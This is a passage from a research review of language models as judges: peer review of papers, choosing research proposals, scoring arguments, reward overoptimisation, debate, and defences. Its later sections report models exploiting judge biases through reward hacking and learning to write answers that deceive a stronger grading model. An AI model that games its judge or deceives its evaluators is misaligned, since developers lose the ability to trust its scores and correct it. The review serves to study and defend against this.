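In the survey's 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews led by 0.67 for identifying technical errors and 0.48 for thoroughness. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, to contain technical errors of their own and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions. About 49% of the committee members who answered agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation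 of the paper.

Participation was voluntary, and authors had a stake in the result. They may have preferred the AI reviews partly because these offered advice, while human reviews came with a score that could get their paper rejected. Committee members also leaned towards the AI reviews, though less strongly than authors did.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, got a much worse result. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Alharbi had planted 145 errors in 55 of them, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results.

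| Reviewer | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues, full system | 64% |
| Biswas and colleagues, single prompt | 43% |
| Alharbi, with an instruction to verify claims | 22% |
| Alharbi, ordinary prompt | 12% |

The two sets of errors differ, so the table is not a ranking. Within each study, asking for more checking considerably raised the share of errors caught, which suggests that checking explains part of the gap between the studies. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the models, since AAAI used a frontier system and Alharbi's two models were already old. Alharbi also counted an error as caught only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong.

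The audit found other failures that AAAI's survey could not have shown. Half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described those figures anyway. When the models were given the figures, they caught fewer errors and gave higher scores. Human reviewers had given an average of 3.4 to clearly rejected papers and 6.8 to clearly accepted ones. Working from the text alone, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, so their scores contained almost no information about quality. Attaching prestigious or obscure institutions to a paper made no difference, but this is only weak evidence against bias because the models hardly distinguished between papers at all.

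Not all newer models rate papers too generously. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared ratings by 12 models with human ratings of 898 papers. Llama 3.3 70B was too generous by 1.5 to 2.4 points out of ten, depending on the conference, whereas GPT-5.4 was about half a point harsher than the human reviewers on two sets of ICLR papers. A constant error of this kind is easier to correct than poor ranking, because it can simply be subtracted.

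The case against automated scoring is strongest for ranking. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of only 0.15 between the scores of AI and human reviewers, but 0.49 between the AI reviewers themselves. They also examined 8,015 ICLR papers that had at least one human review and at least one that detection software classed as AI-generated. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. This comparison is a little unfair to the AI reviews. The human average usually included more reviews, because most ICLR reviews were not AI-generated, and conference officials may have given less weight to reviews that seemed machine-written.

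Baumann and colleagues' other objection is that AI reviews are too alike. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in a Claude-based reviewer's comments on 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in ordinary ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Conferences ask for several reviews because different people notice different problems. Baumann and colleagues argue that automated reviewing must preserve this diversity and resist authors who tailor their papers to the AI reviewer. Even then, they argue, the community would have to decide who is accountable for mistakes.

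Human reviewers also often disagree with each other. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of those papers, and rerunning the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. An experiment in 2014 had given similar results. If each committee accepts about a quarter of papers, 23% disagreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4. This inconsistency partly explains why AI reviewers have low agreement with human ones, and it means no judge could match human decisions very closely. But it can't explain why AI reviewers agree with each other so much more than with people. They seem to be responding to something that human reviewers either miss or don't care about.

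A randomised trial at ICML 2026 provides little evidence about language models as judges, because neither of the policies it compared allowed a model to assess papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of the two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them only to understand a paper and polish their own text. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were almost identical. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use.

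Rules elsewhere range from prohibition to official AI reviews. ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to write reviews with a model's help, while NeurIPS 2025 prohibited this. ICML rejected 497 papers after catching reviewers who had agreed not to use models and then used them. The US National Institutes of Health barred grant reviewers from using generative AI in 2023, mainly to keep applications confidential. The journal publisher Elsevier has told reviewers not to upload manuscripts to such tools. Confidentiality would be a concern even if a model judged perfectly, although running the model on the funder's own computers might address it.

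### Choosing which research to do

Unlike peer reviewers, who see finished work, people who allocate money or computing time have to judge proposals before there are any results. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, get some ground truth for such judgements by reconstructing experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and inserting a methodological flaw into a copy of each. The judge must pick the sound version in both presentation orders, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Human checkers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so faulty pairs may account for some of the failures.

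The models' verdicts were highly sensitive to the order of the two proposals in each pair, probably because the proposals are almost identical. Models also tended to favour flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. This makes them less reliable judges of research, because mistakes that look competent usually look specific and conventional.

A research proposal can be sound and still not be worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and for which the researchers reported strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated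 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

The standard error of a 60% score on 92 pairs is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Fable 5 was therefore probably worse than the researchers, and it may have been no better than chance. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which means it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on pairs like these, models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question it was given. An experienced researcher might prefer the proposal that drifts towards a better question.

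Other leading models did worse. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, and almost every model in the test was within two standard deviations of it.

The 77% human figure also needs caution, because it applies to pairs that the benchmark's makers selected for people's confidence about them. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Both figures measure agreement, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. A model with excellent but unusual judgement would therefore fail TASTE. There is no sign that current models have such judgement, but the test could not detect it if they did.

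Models are far better at solving problems that have a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3.

The physicists asked for numerical answers because using a language model as the grader would add another source of error. This still left some room for error, since two problems did not fully specify their conventions. Solving a problem is also a different skill from judging which problems deserve solving. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after choosing the right question, and that agents have not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. A high score for calculation is therefore weak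 evidence that a model can judge proposals.

### Arguments

Arguments have the weakest ground truth. In one study, 12 open-weight models compared pairs of arguments on their logic, rhetoric and handling of opposing views. The best model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.49 with human judgements. Fewer than 8% of the models' verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the runs, so random variation was not the main reason agreement was only moderate.

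Results for whole speeches are similar. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) used 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. They replaced one human rater at a time with one of 23 models and measured agreement with another human. A few models, including Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with humans at least as well as humans usually agreed with each other. Stronger models generally ranked speeches much as humans did but gave lower scores. For speeches by GPT-2, a primitive model from 2019, Qwen's average score was about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Qwen may well have judged these speeches better, since such text can flow nicely while arguing very little, but the data contain only opinions and can't show whose scores were more accurate.

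The raters were also judging whether the text was a good opening speech for its side, so a speech could deserve a 5 and still rest on a false premise. The strongest judges rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, which is decent evidence that the model argues persuasively but almost no evidence about whether its conclusions were correct.

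## What happens when the judge becomes the target

An author can revise a paper until a model rates it highly, and a developer can train a system on millions of a judge's verdicts. Some authors have already tried to manipulate automated reviewers. A judge that is accurate on ordinary work can fail when people optimize for its scores, because the highest-scoring work includes a disproportionate share that the judge overrates.

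### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge's score equals true quality plus a random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any lead over the mean score is then luck, so an essay that scores 4 points above average should be about 2 points better than average. Picking the top scorer still makes sense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that noise of this kind can't make quality fall as the score rises. Quality falls only if the judge is worse at judging unusual work. For example, a judge may have learned that answers with many citations tend to be good, which stops being true once writers add citations to raise their scores.

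Gao and colleagues measured the effect without paying for human ratings. A large reward model (a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer) stood in for the human raters, and its choices served as training data for smaller reward models. A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, a small reward model picked the best one, and the large one scored the pick. This "true" quality followed a simple curve:

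quality = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how much the selected answers differ from the model's ordinary output. The initial gain depends on α, and β sets how fast the judge's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at 1.25 above its starting level when d = 2.5 and returns to that level when d = 5.

When a judge picks the best of n answers, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d is its square root. For the best of 16, d is about 1.35 and the gain is 0.99, or four-fifths of the maximum. Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 answers, and falling back to the starting level about 200 billion. With these values, choosing among a few drafts is fairly safe. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, can move it much further from its original output. Its gain curve, d(α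 − β log d), also rises and then falls.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n selection after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they extended the results to 60,000. Larger judges and more training data both delayed the decline.

Training the judge on more data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the judge's training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K is well above log M, further optimisation doesn't help and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

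### Training on a model's verdicts

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model on another model's preferences or scores instead of human ones. It puts far more pressure on a judge than any author could. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced an influential version, which replaced human labels for harmful answers with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, used a principle to criticise its answers and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewrites. In the second stage, the model wrote pairs of answers and a language model chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human ratings of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

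Developers have since extended the method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a move from preference labels to rubric-based rewards, which allow reinforcement learning on tasks without checkable answers. An answer's reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that it earns. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model describes a version in which the model ranks its own answers against rubrics. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists both human and AI feedback among the model's training methods.

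The case for AI feedback is that it seems to work about as well as human feedback and costs much less. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared the two on summaries and dialogue in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human raters preferred the summaries of a model trained with AI feedback to a baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained with human feedback. In dialogue, 88% of the AI-feedback model's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's.

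Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without a language model matched earlier human labels on 81% of the uncontroversial items and 76% of the more subjective ones. People working with a language model and retrieved examples matched 93% and 84%. This is good evidence for using models alongside people, but weaker evidence for using them instead of people.

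A judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers can still be a bad training target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, score the model on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. If Claude were just stricter by a constant amount, its scores would be lower throughout, but they would not fall while the other judge's rose.

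A model in training can exploit even a small bias in its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. The model they were training exploited the preference in six of eight settings, and did so sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Training with an unaltered judge raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Sycophancy and self-preference that look like small errors in a single review could therefore do much more damage in training.

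A better judge reduces the problem considerably. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often three leading models unanimously rejected a training judge's decision that a model had newly learned to satisfy a criterion. In medicine, the share rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training when GPT-4o mini was the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion.

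But even perfect marking can't fix a bad rubric. Leading models compared the medical model trained under the stronger judge with the original model. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90% of the rubric's weight, so the model could gain by adding material and lost little by adding errors. The judges may have preferred the original partly because its answers had less padding, but the trained model also made more incorrect claims.

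A strong second judge can be fooled too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B and used them to train other models. With judges that gave a score immediately, GPT-OSS-120B's own ratings of the trained models eventually fell, as in the 2022 experiments. With judges that reasoned first, its ratings stayed high because the models had learned to write answers that deceived it. Such answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which preferred one small model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Before they were used to train other models, the two kinds of judge had differed much less in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary answers, so that test gave little warning of these results.

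This result weakens all the studies that use a stronger model as the standard of quality, including those that found no problem. AI feedback probably matches human feedback when the judge is good and training stops early enough. There is much weaker evidence that it remains safe under prolonged training.

### Weak judges of stronger models

Researchers can check a weak judge against a stronger one, but they have no stronger judge for the strongest model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which a weaker judge ranks the best model last. The judge marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every model it evaluates gets right all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge counts each of these extra correct answers as a mistake, so models with more correct answers score lower.

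One remedy is to get trusted labels for a small sample, measure the judge's average error there, and correct its average verdict on a much larger set. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can help. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, the squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and truth is at most 0.5. The judge can multiply the value of the trusted labels by at most

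1 / (1 − ρ²) ≤ 2

The judge can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed, so 1,000 trusted labels plus unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth no more than 2,000 trusted labels alone.

For example, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and the judge's verdicts are also correct 90% of the time, with its only errors being right answers it marks wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels without it. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would save no labels. In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

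The theorem covers estimates of a model's average score from randomly chosen questions, on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. It doesn't rule out a weaker judge finding a particular mistake. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that rankings by uncorrected judges were robust on many datasets, though not all. But a user needs some trusted labels to find out whether the rankings are robust on their own dataset.

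Debate is meant to make judging easier than answering. In the version that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a falsehood is easier than finding the truth. If a false conclusion rests on 50 steps, at least one step or premise must be wrong, so the opponent can point to it and the judge can check that one rather than the whole argument.

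Debate fails if the opponent can tell that a conclusion is false but can't find the flaw in a deliberately convoluted argument for it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. Their proof assumes, roughly, that small errors about individual steps don't change the conclusion, which isn't true of every argument.

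In encouraging early experiments in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. Without the debates, the judges were almost guessing, and scored 48% and 60%. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate, so optimising against a judge seems less dangerous when an opponent is rewarded for exposing the errors.

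Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in the same year. On every task, debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of this second comparison were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Part of the benefit in both experiments therefore came from the debaters passing on information to the judge.

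In a looser kind of debate, several models exchange arguments until they settle on an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Judge?*, found that these exchanges drift towards majority voting and that the growing transcript adds noise. The models also tended to accept plausible misinformation on factual questions. They were better at telling good reasoning from bad, but this ability was fragile under pressure. This is a problem for debates about facts, because a judge that can't recognise a plausible falsehood gains little from hearing someone deny it.

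### Research with a measurable goal

Weak judgement matters less when a program can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked AI agents to reduce ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy in small models. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them and used the scores to improve the next attempt. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers.

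The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method but couldn't revise it after seeing results. Still, being able to try many ideas with little effort is a real advantage, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their performance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had also reported, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), that agents outperformed human researchers, in their case at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

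The agents were optimising benchmark scores, so Goodhart's law should apply to them too. Chen and colleagues tested for this by trying the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over, which is much better evidence of real improvement than a high score on the original benchmarks.

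Agents may still fail at alignment research that nobody knows how to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could look compelling yet contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. The argument is plausible, given how poorly models chose between research proposals in TASTE, but it doesn't show how often such errors would occur.

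### Defences

A penalty for gaming, such as the one QURI reserved the right to apply in its Fermi contest but never used, only works if someone notices the gaming. Keeping the rubric secret is a more obvious defence, and probably a decent one against a person who submits a single entry. It is weak against training, because a model can learn to exploit a hidden rubric from the scores alone, as the models trained by Mahmoud and colleagues did.

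Randomly hiding part of the rubric at each training step works a little better. Yang and colleagues hid about 30% or 50% of the criteria each time, so that no single shortcut would always raise the score. Late in training, this raised the score from the stronger judge by up to 3 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science one. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the science run, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. The peaks were similar, so stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have worked nearly as well.

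The training judge's score doesn't reveal that moment, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They measure how much the model's answers change when it is shown the rubric, since the difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In their four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the highest score from the panel of leading models. Developers can also fix the rubric before training starts, which is the approach in *RubricArmor* (2026). That seems a sensible place to begin, given how little weight the medical rubrics put on avoiding errors.

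Changing the judge helps with biases particular to one judge. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) found that a single judge's bias could differ by up to 1.7 points out of ten depending on which model it was scoring, while leading models are often less than half a point apart. Rotating through five judges cancels the differences between them while using only one judge per answer, but, as with averaging, any bias that all the judges share remains. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test rotation against gaming, and the trick that fooled both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 suggests that a varied panel may offer less protection than it seems to.

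At a minimum, the judge that evaluates a finished system should not have been used to build it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a post from the University of New Hampshire, warns that search systems increasingly use the same kind of model to select their results and to grade them. A high grade may then show only that the system has learned to imitate the judge.

Human spot checks are the best of these defences where people can recognise a bad answer. If 3% of a judge's verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. Random sampling is the right way to estimate the judge's average error, and people's verdicts on the sample provide the trusted labels needed for Dorner and colleagues' correction. But choosing winners by the judge's score concentrates its mistakes among them, so people should also check the highest-scoring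 work in a contest or training run, without seeing the judge's score.
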